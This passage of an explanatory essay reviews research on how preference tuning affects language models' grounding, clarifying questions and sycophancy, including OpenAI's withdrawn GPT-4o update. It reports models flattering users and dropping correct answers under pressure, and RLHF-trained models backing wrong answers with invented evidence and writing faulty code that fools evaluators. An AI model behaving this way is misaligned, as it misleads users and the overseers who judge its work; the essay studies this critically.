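| Fundraising | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 produced, on average, 77.5% fewer grounding acts than people. (A plain average of the nine gaps in the table gives about 73%.) The gap varies a lot. In English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did.

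A model could match people's rates and still ask at the wrong moments, so the researchers also measured agreement turn by turn with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of turns on which the person and the model did the same thing, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both ask a follow-up on 30% of turns, they will match by chance on $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 58\%$ of turns. If they match on 79%, then $\kappa = 0.21/0.42 = 0.5$. GPT-3.5 averaged a $\kappa$ of 0.11 for both follow-ups and acknowledgements, and almost exactly 0 for clarifications. Two people don't respond identically either, so perfect agreement would be the wrong standard. In a smaller comparison on the emotional support conversations, agreement between people ranged from 0.30 to 0.48.

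In this experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote one message at a time into conversations between other people, so the results show how it tends to respond, but not whether anyone would have misunderstood it.

### What preference tuning changed

GPT-3.5 had gone through several kinds of training, and any of them could have caused the gap. One hint is that a version OpenAI trained with an older procedure asked follow-up questions in 29% of the emotional support turns, close to the human rate of 28%.

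To separate the causes, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and repeated the test at ten points in each. The first stage was supervised tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations. It had no measurable effect on how closely the model's grounding acts matched people's. The second was DPO, which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The match worsened as DPO continued. The correlation between training steps and agreement with people was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

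DPO training started from the supervised version that agreed best with people. Some of that version's lead was probably due to chance, which would exaggerate any initial drop in agreement but wouldn't produce a steady decline afterwards.

In this run, DPO mainly damaged the model's timing. Its agreement with humans about when to use follow-up questions, acknowledgements and clarifications fell for all three. But DPO did not simply make the model ask less. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of turns to 16%, while clarifications rose from 0.5% to 0.9% and acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%, well above the human rate.

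Because the preferences in this run came from a model rather than people, Shaikh and colleagues also tested existing Llama models that other researchers had tuned on three collections of human preferences. The results went in the same direction. DPO lowered the frequency of grounding acts by 12.1% and agreement with people by 42.5%. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used with a separate reward model, lowered them by 7.0% and 39.0%.

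The training data suggest a reason. In the model-made collection, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. These figures count all questions, many of which presumably clarify nothing. We can estimate how strong the preference is by assuming that the two answers in a pair contain questions independently. Then only the preferred answer has one in $0.138 \times 0.816 = 11.3\%$ of pairs, and only the rejected answer has one in $0.184 \times 0.862 = 15.9\%$. When only one answer contains a question, that answer is therefore preferred about 42% of the time.

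That preference is mild, but tuning can amplify it. If nothing else about the answers mattered, fully optimizing the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the model's odds of avoiding questions by $(15.8/11.2)^{10}$, or about 30. Real training stops well short of this optimum.

Shaikh and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary, ask follow-ups and acknowledge what people said. In emotional support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 11% of turns to 42%, about one and a half times the human rate. The model's agreement with people on when to ask them more than doubled, from 0.12 to 0.26, although the paper calls the improvement minimal. Agreement on acknowledgements hardly changed, and agreement on clarifications fell slightly below chance.

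### Twelve baskets, four rounds

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, repeated the matching task with live partners. A director described 12 pictures of baskets, in order, by text chat. A matcher, who had the same 12 pictures and four others, had to pick out the right ones and put them in the same order. The partners could exchange as many messages as they liked. They did the task four times, with the same baskets in a new order each time. The baskets had no obvious names, so each pair had to come up with its own.

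The 89 pairs covered every combination of people and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model when the researchers chose it. The table gives each group's accuracy in the first round and the average change from one round to the next.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | −75 |
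| GPT-5.2 directing a person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | −25 |
| A person directing GPT-5.2 | 22 | below 80% | −1.1 points | −129 |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | +11 |

The changes in accuracy are statistically clear in every row except the third, but the change in the number of words is clear only for human pairs, who got steadily more accurate while writing less. By the third round, one pair had settled on "scary rodent" as a name for a basket. Others referred directly to their shared history, as in "the one we worked hard on last time".

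When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell at a rate that would take it to about 40% by the fourth round. GPT-5.2 kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked. It also sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which explains part of the fall. These ordering errors are serious for a director, but they come from failing to keep track of the list and have little to do with what the partner knows.

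As a matcher, GPT-5.2 tended to repeat the whole description back before asking for confirmation, while people wrote "done" or "got it". Confirmation is a grounding act, so counting such acts would have made GPT-5.2 look good at grounding. But its human partners found this exhausting and rated it below 3 out of 5 for capability, helpfulness and adaptability. People with human partners rated them between 4.25 and 4.88.

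Zeng and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning mode to keep its replies fast, although the prompt still asked it to think briefly before each message. In follow-up runs, they paired copies of GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning. These pairs averaged at least 10 of 12 baskets correct in every round, with no comparable decline. Zeng and colleagues see the lack of steady improvement as a sign of missing common ground, but a pair that starts with 11 or 12 baskets right has almost no room to improve. The pairs' continued wordiness is better evidence for their view. Each setting had only one or two runs, and none included a person, so we don't know whether reasoning would improve the mixed pairs' performance.

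The experiment also doesn't show how much of this comes from RLHF, because it didn't compare the finished model with an otherwise identical one that had no preference tuning. Shaikh and colleagues mention that preference tuning tends to make answers longer, so it may have contributed to the long descriptions. The wrong ordering looks more like a problem of memory or attention.

GPT-5.2's failures may also be partly specific to working with people. Zeng and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment, by Jones and colleagues, in which pairs of models and pairs of people both became more accurate and more consistent in their wording over 50 rounds of matching abstract figures. Human-model pairs did poorly, even when the prompt asked the model for shorter and more humanlike descriptions.

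Even if a model steadily shortened its descriptions, that wouldn't prove it keeps track of what its partner knows, because it might only be copying wording from the transcript. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a paper on research methods, proposes a stricter test that keeps the information the same and varies only whether the partners share it. Researchers could give a model the same transcript twice and, in one of the two runs, tell it that a new partner has just taken over. A speaker who tracks common ground would go back to a fuller description for the new partner. The basket experiment had no such condition.

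### Forgetting what a partner said

A puzzle task shows similar problems on a smaller scale. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people each worked with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. A helper could see a pattern of four pieces and had to get a worker to build it from a set of 24. Each of the four puzzles used the same four pieces, so partners could save effort by agreeing on names for them. In half the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress.

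Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the work, but they didn't improve with practice in either condition. Partners shared few phrases, and they shared fewer over time. A person might write "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept describing the colour and pattern in full. In one exchange, a person asked GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece after placing it, and had to ask again when the piece came up in the next puzzle. In another, a worker who couldn't share their screen asked "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and gave the next instruction, when it would have helped to ask what the worker had placed.

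Partners agreed on a way of talking, but mostly because the people changed theirs. GPT-4.1 used identification numbers to move pieces, and some participants began using the numbers too, even though they had to remember them or ask for a list.

Poelitz and colleagues expected partners without a shared view to ask more questions and make more corrections, as people do when working with each other, but these partners did less of both. When nothing on the screen revealed a mistake, each partner mostly accepted what the other wrote. People may be partly responsible, since Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less willing to repair misunderstandings with a partner they believed to be an AI.

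Laboratory tasks might exaggerate all this, but logs of real use suggest a similar imbalance. In 2025, Shaikh and colleagues analysed conversations from sources including Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection of chats. According to Zeng and colleagues, the study found that models started grounding far less often than people did, and that early failures predicted trouble later in the conversation. A confusing request could produce both, so the early failures may not have caused the later trouble.

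### Working out what somebody wants

People often ask a chatbot to do something without saying exactly what they want. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, gave 14 models vague requests from simulated users to test understanding separately from carrying out the task. A user looking for a toy excavator might begin with "I need something to keep him busy". The model could talk to the user for up to 15 turns and then had to pick the intended task from 15 candidates, so guessing would succeed 7% of the time.

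The models picked correctly 22% of the time on average for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computer tasks. The best single result was 61%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on computer tasks. Some models hardly used the conversation. GPT-5.4, for example, typically decided after one or two turns. Dai and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting available, as Zeng and colleagues did in their main experiment, so the scores may understate what these models can do.

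Fifty people then took the assistant's place on five shopping tasks that started from somewhat clearer requests. They identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the typical one. When the researchers gave the models transcripts of the people's conversations and asked them to guess the product, the typical model's accuracy rose to 49.5%. The models were therefore weak at asking the right questions, since they could draw the right conclusion once someone else had asked them.

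That is a neat result, but it comes from only five products. People did far better than most models on antacids and wellington boots, but worse on dog treats, which half of the models identified every time.

Asking more isn't always better, either. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored whole conversations about ambiguous questions. Models gained points for identifying the user's meaning and lost points for the text they produced and for mistakes such as asking something irrelevant or carrying on after the meaning was clear. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both identified the meaning about 79% of the time, but GPT-4.1 averaged 1.2 turns and scored 0.66 overall, while Llama averaged 2.1 turns and scored 0.44.

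GPT-4.1 did well here, where one well-chosen question can settle which of two meanings someone intends, but poorly on the puzzles, which required it to retain and reuse what its partner had told it.

### Giving a question credit for its answer

Suppose a shopper in a chat asks "What size is that jacket?" and could mean either of two jackets. "Medium" is a complete answer and might be right, while "Which jacket do you mean?" gives the shopper no information yet. A rater comparing the two replies has to imagine the rest of the conversation to see why the second might be better.

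Decision theory gives a way to value the question. Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $U(y)$ the worth of a final answer $y$ to the user, and $o$ the user's reply to question $a$. Then the value of asking is

$$V(a\mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h]$$

The first term is the model's expected result if it waits for the reply, and the second is its expected result if it answers now. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) used conversations about shopping in which a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two equally likely jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking first scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With only one jacket in view, asking just lowers the score from 1 to 0.9.

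The open model they started with, Qwen2.5-7B, asked a question in 52% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 74% of the cases that needed one. Most of its questions were offers to help with something else. After the researchers trained it to imitate an ideal player, it asked in every ambiguous case and no others, and its average score rose from 0.49 to 0.94. Further reinforcement learning with two standard methods didn't improve on this, and the researchers' own method only matched it.

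This was an easy version of the problem, because the model got a list of the possible objects and had nothing to ask when the list contained only one. But it shows that imitation can teach a model when to ask if the examples demonstrate it. This helps explain why supervised tuning did not improve grounding in Shaikh and colleagues' experiment, where only 12% of the example conversations contained any question from the assistant.

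Ideal examples are hard to come by for open-ended requests, so other researchers reward the result of a whole conversation. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. An assistant built on Qwen3-8B could then question a simulated user who knew the full description, after which it wrote its own version. The reward was the share of missing details that this version contained:

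$$r = \frac{\text{missing details recovered}}{\text{details removed}}$$

The assistant could ask one question for each missing detail. Individual questions received no reward, but training reinforced them when their conversation recovered more details than other conversations about the same picture. The share of details recovered rose from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant couldn't ask questions, its results did not improve with training (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

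The improvement also appeared with human participants. Seventy-six people tried to recreate photographs with the original assistant and the trained one, and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. Their images were closer to the photographs when they used the trained assistant. They also answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished about a minute and a half sooner, although both questions and answers were longer. The study didn't test whether the assistant could stop at the right time, because it kept asking questions until the participant stopped answering. In simulations where the assistant could end the questioning, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

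The gains were smaller in Dai and colleagues' shopping task, where they trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward for ranking the right product highly and a small penalty for each turn. Its accuracy rose from 15.2% to 23.6%, compared with 19.6% after supervised tuning alone. The training had a larger effect on how often conversations ended with the model confidently choosing the wrong product, which fell from 53% to 19%.

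Rewards can also encourage models to adapt their wording. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained models through text-only reference games. The models learned to shorten their messages by up to 26% as a game went on. This is closer to a conceptual pact than anything in the clarification studies, but the method hasn't yet been tested with pictures and a human partner, as in the baskets test.

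### Where the fault lies

Shaikh and colleagues found that grounding declined whether the preference data came from people or from a model. In both cases, the person or model chose between replies at a single point in a conversation. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that raters who disagree about much else can still agree on whether a reply is accurate, relevant and clear, so the data come to favour replies that are immediately useful. Khebour and Krishnaswamy likewise note that a label on a single reply can't reflect how the answer to a question helps later in the conversation.

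DPO can learn from any preference pairs, so it isn't the cause of the problem either. Khebour and Krishnaswamy describe ACT (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which builds DPO pairs to contrast asking for clarification with answering. Another 2025 method, from Zhang and colleagues, simulates the next turns of a conversation to determine which question is better, then trains on those preferences.

All this makes the rating of single answers the more likely cause, but the studies with the largest gains did more than score whole conversations. They also replaced human raters with simulated users whose wishes the researchers knew exactly. These studies show that a model can learn to ask questions when its reward depends on the outcome, but not that people who judged whole conversations would reward the same behaviour.

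Questions are a nuisance as well as a help, so a rater who remembers being pestered might mark down a conversation that ended well. Participants in the photograph study answered a median of three questions per picture, although they were allowed fifteen and could earn a bonus for a close match. Letting raters talk to the model may not be enough either. One of the three collections of human judgments used to train the Llama models came from Anthropic, whose raters chatted with the model but still judged one reply at a time. Because the training mixed this collection with others, we can't tell whether it worked any better than they did.

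Learning to ask would also supply only part of what Clark and Brennan describe. In the photograph study, the assistant sent its final description to the image generator without showing it to the participant. Participants could answer questions but couldn't correct what the assistant made of their answers, so the conversation had no acceptance phase for the description, which mattered most. The assistant therefore met only part of the last of the four tests of grounding, which is whether a model can act or ask, and be corrected.

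A direct comparison would have two groups of people talk to the same model, then train a separate copy on each group's ratings. One group would choose between single replies, and the other would judge complete conversations after seeing what the model did with their request. If only the second group's copy learned to ask clarifying questions at the right moments, the first copy's failure would come from having people rate single replies.

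## Does human approval teach what is true and accepted, or what pleases?

Raters who judged whole conversations might teach a model to ask better questions, but the model would still learn from their approval. A community can correct a speaker by its standards only if people approve of what is true or accepted and object to the rest, but people also approve of things because they are pleasant to hear.

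A user of the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where strangers vote on who was in the wrong, asked about hanging their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply explained that the lack of bins was deliberate and that visitors should take their rubbish home. The Decoder reports that when researchers gave GPT-4o the same case, its answer sided with the litterer, called the intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

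This is *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Agreeing with someone who is right doesn't count, which makes sycophancy harder to measure.

### Do raters prefer flattery?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is human feedback, and much of the evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants of the time. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

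To find the cause, they analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer they preferred. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

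In another experiment, crowdworkers chose between a helpful correction of somebody else's misconception and a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception. They usually preferred the correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, and when they chose the wrong answer, it was probably because they believed it rather than because it flattered them, since the misconception wasn't their own.

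In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and separated justified from unjustified agreement with the user. A model scored how far each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more than the other, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

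| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three collections, so the overall preference for agreement was weak. Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred agreement much less strongly for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones.

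Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern. Its voters are users who wrote the prompts themselves, so an agreeable answer flatters them. Anthropic's crowdworkers were playing the part of a user, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study how values differ. The difference in results is what we would expect if people judge flattery more leniently when it is directed at them. But the three collections also contain different prompts and answers, so we can't be sure that the voter's position explains the difference.

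### From a mild preference to a habit

RLHF can turn a mild preference into a strong habit, as the calculation about clarifying questions showed. When one answer in Anthropic's data agreed more with the user than the other did, people preferred it 59% of the time. If nothing else mattered, fully optimising the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35.

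Other things do matter, however. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are sycophantic. The best model under the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so as the penalty for drifting gets weaker, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{d(1/\beta)} = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{syc}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where $\bar r_{\text{syc}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{other}}$ are the average rewards of the model's sycophantic answers and its other answers. Sycophancy grows if the sycophantic answers score better on average. If they also tend to be wrong or unhelpful, they may score worse, and then preference tuning reduces sycophancy.

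Sharma and colleagues found that using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but some kinds increased during reinforcement learning with the same reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both cause such increases.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the three models' average score on each test. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

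| Kind of sycophancy | After pre-training | After imitating example answers | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a right answer under pressure | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Siding with the user's opinions | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, and its average effect across all nine was only +0.3 points. The large rise in the last row came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers. The biggest late increase, 11.7 points for one model on opinions, came after preference tuning, in an additional stage that used rewards a program could check.

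This is good evidence that preference tuning does not create most sycophancy, at least in small open models. It is weaker evidence that human approval does not cause sycophancy, because example answers often come from other chatbots, which may have learned to please raters. Open recipes also often have models make the comparisons instead of people.

Sharma and colleagues argued in 2023 that even if human approval doesn't cause sycophancy, it fails to correct it. Their model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. If the reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, training should have removed it, but it didn't.

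### When the judge can't check

Approval can also diverge from truth without flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Human evaluators also had the story, but only three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to test it.

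| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed after RLHF, but they argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with more believable invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

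In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the code behind these well-known results. During training, the software cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward model never received the story, so it couldn't have recognised a right answer.

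Chandna and colleagues then gave both of them the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. With a reward model trained on general human preferences, RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but withheld the story again, as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the gain. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although the software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

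Wen and colleagues' figures therefore probably overstate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The two papers still show that grounding depends heavily on whether the judge has access to what an answer is about. A judge who sees only the argument can reward it only for sounding right. Under the third test (whether the world determines what counts as an error), the story could determine errors only once the reward model received it.

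### Whose standards?

Anyone who has the story can check an answer about it. Moral opinions and ways of speaking have no such neutral reference, so it matters more whose standards the raters apply.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compares models' answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans, where a score of 1 would mean identical distributions of answers. OpenAI's davinci, trained only to predict text, was closest to people who hadn't finished high school (0.810) and furthest from postgraduates (0.784). A later model that OpenAI tuned with human feedback, text-davinci-003, was closest to postgraduates (0.703) and furthest from people who hadn't finished high school (0.664). Its scores were lower for every educational group, perhaps because its answers were less varied, but they fell least for postgraduates. These models are old and differ in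 other ways besides the use of feedback, so the comparison only suggests that tuning can change whose opinions a model resembles.

People want different things from AI, so a broader group of raters wouldn't settle the matter. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about their ideal AI. Truthfulness came up in 49% of responses, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Some people wanted a humanlike manner or strict guardrails, and others objected to them. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which raters can't express by choosing between two answers.

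RLHF pools such preferences and pushes the model towards giving the majority's favourite answer almost every time, even when a sizeable minority of raters would choose differently.

Training on human approval can hold a minority dialect to the wrong standards. In African American Language, "she be working" means that she usually works, which mainstream English needs an adverb to express. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often scored texts in African American Language below matching texts in mainstream English, and were about 4% less accurate, on average, at predicting people's preferences between texts in that dialect. A model that learns from such scores learns to treat one community's correct usage as a mistake. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could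 reward stereotypes. Prompting them to take a group's perspective wasn't enough to fix this.

Tuning a model for each person is one possible remedy, but so far it has added little. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated models' answers two years earlier. In blind conversations, participants preferred a model tuned on everybody's ratings to a generic one, but a model tuned to their own ratings did only marginally better than the one tuned on everybody's.

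Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the earlier ratings and found that people differed in stable ways, such as how much they favoured long answers. But with about six conversations per person, they couldn't estimate these differences well. Knowing about the individual improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. Ratings were also related to length, formatting and refusals at least as strongly as to rough text-based measures of the qualities people had said they wanted.

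Raters can also express a preference only when the answers they are shown differ on it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment data, argues that the standard method of collecting preferences therefore can't teach a model some preferences. For example, if both answers take the same political view, a rater who disagrees with it can only choose the better-written one.

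### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model's responses validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes the sycophancy of a ChatGPT update to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update used as an additional reward. OpenAI notes that these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates these causes, so we don't know how much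 the ratings contributed.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call".

The testers had studied OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, which discourage sycophancy. They were therefore better placed than users to notice a breach, although users had far more conversations with the model.

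### What flattery does to people later

A thumbs-up records a user's immediate reaction to an answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the later effects. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

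They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. The study measured intentions, so we don't know how many people failed to apologise.

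Sycophantic chatbots seem to have small effects over several weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with a sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with other people, but they became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people preferred the sycophantic chatbot to neutral and challenging ones, mostly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to.

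Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a more reassuring result. They had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger. Their ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the option a person leaned towards than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

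These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattering advice with no advice, while the other two studies compared it with less flattering advice. A flattering adviser can be more useful than none and still be worse than a candid one. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that their chatbot's moderating effect shrank when they made it more sycophantic.

It is less clear how much flattery people want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But the ordinary chatbot already flattered them, and few of the decisions were as personal as the problems in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

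### Has sycophancy fallen?

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, and to give testers' doubts more weight when quantitative test results look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, also promised changes to training and to the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives. These steps are sensible, but we can't tell from the announcements whether they worked.

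Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the researchers' own chatbot. Newer models showed no trend towards more sycophancy, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't mean sycophancy has fallen.

Current models differ widely in how much they defer to the user's views. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the view that the user's wording implies. Among the flagship models of June 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. So developers can evidently build a model that hardly defers in conversation, but every model tested deferred much more when the user gave it instructions instead of chatting.

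Sycophancy scores also depend heavily on the test. *FIGS* (2026) re-examined 40 cases that a common benchmark had flagged as giving in to the user, and found that the model had made a valid correction in 9. Other benchmarks count any warmth as sycophancy, so a model can improve its score by becoming cold. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), even phrasing the user's view as a question instead of a statement changes the results substantially.

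Many tests also start with a blank conversation, but chat apps increasingly store information about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a user profile before the question raised unjustified agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. A model that does well on a standard test may therefore agree with its regular users without justification more often than its score suggests.

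There is less evidence on remedies. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model judged, it selected consistently less sycophantic answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and checking preference data for the kinds of claims on which raters reward unjustified agreement. Yang and colleagues would start earlier in training, with the example answers that models imitate.

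### Weak grounding, or the wrong group?

Training on human approval can still teach a model useful things. InstructGPT's raters preferred it to a version that had only imitated example answers, largely because it did what people asked. Kirk and colleagues' participants also preferred the tuned models, although those models had become more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to encourage a relationship with the user. Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment shows that preference tuning can improve accuracy a lot when the judge can check the answer.

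People also learn to speak from approval, and they flatter one another. When people answered the general advice questions in Cheng and colleagues' study, they endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time. The r/AmITheAsshole verdicts, which the models matched so poorly, are themselves decided by votes. The forum's standards are largely what its members approve of, so learning from approval can't be a mistake in itself.

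But those voters are judging someone else's quarrel, while a user who presses thumbs-up is often judging their own. The same person might reward a chatbot for taking their side and then vote against a stranger who behaved just as badly. For flattery, then, the "wrong group" is people grading answers about their own conduct, and recruiting raters from more countries won't help much if they do the same. For dialect, the problem is who the raters are, because speakers of one kind of English are setting the standard for another.

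In both cases the model does receive social correction. When raters can't detect the errors, though, the correction is weak. Even a perfectly representative panel would reward whichever argument sounded best if it didn't have the story and enough time to read it.

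## Do these methods make a model's words refer to things in the world?

A model has to be talking about coconuts to get something wrong about them. So training on people's judgments could help a model's words refer to things even where that training does a poor job of making its statements true.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when a chatbot writes "Paris", the word can be about the city whether or not anybody reads it. By contrast, if ants happen to trace "Paris" in the sand, the marks mean something only to a person who reads them. Coelho Mollo and Millière attribute much of the chatbot's ability to refer to preference tuning and almost none of it to images, a result they call surprising.

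### The argument from preference tuning

Their main argument has four steps:

1. A state inside a system refers to a thing if it carries information about the thing and if evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carries that information.
2. Text carries information about the world, because people who deal with the world wrote it. A model that learns from text can therefore have states that carry this information too.
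3. Preference tuning for factual accuracy keeps states because they carry it.
4. So some states in tuned models refer to things in the world, and so do the words that these states help to produce.

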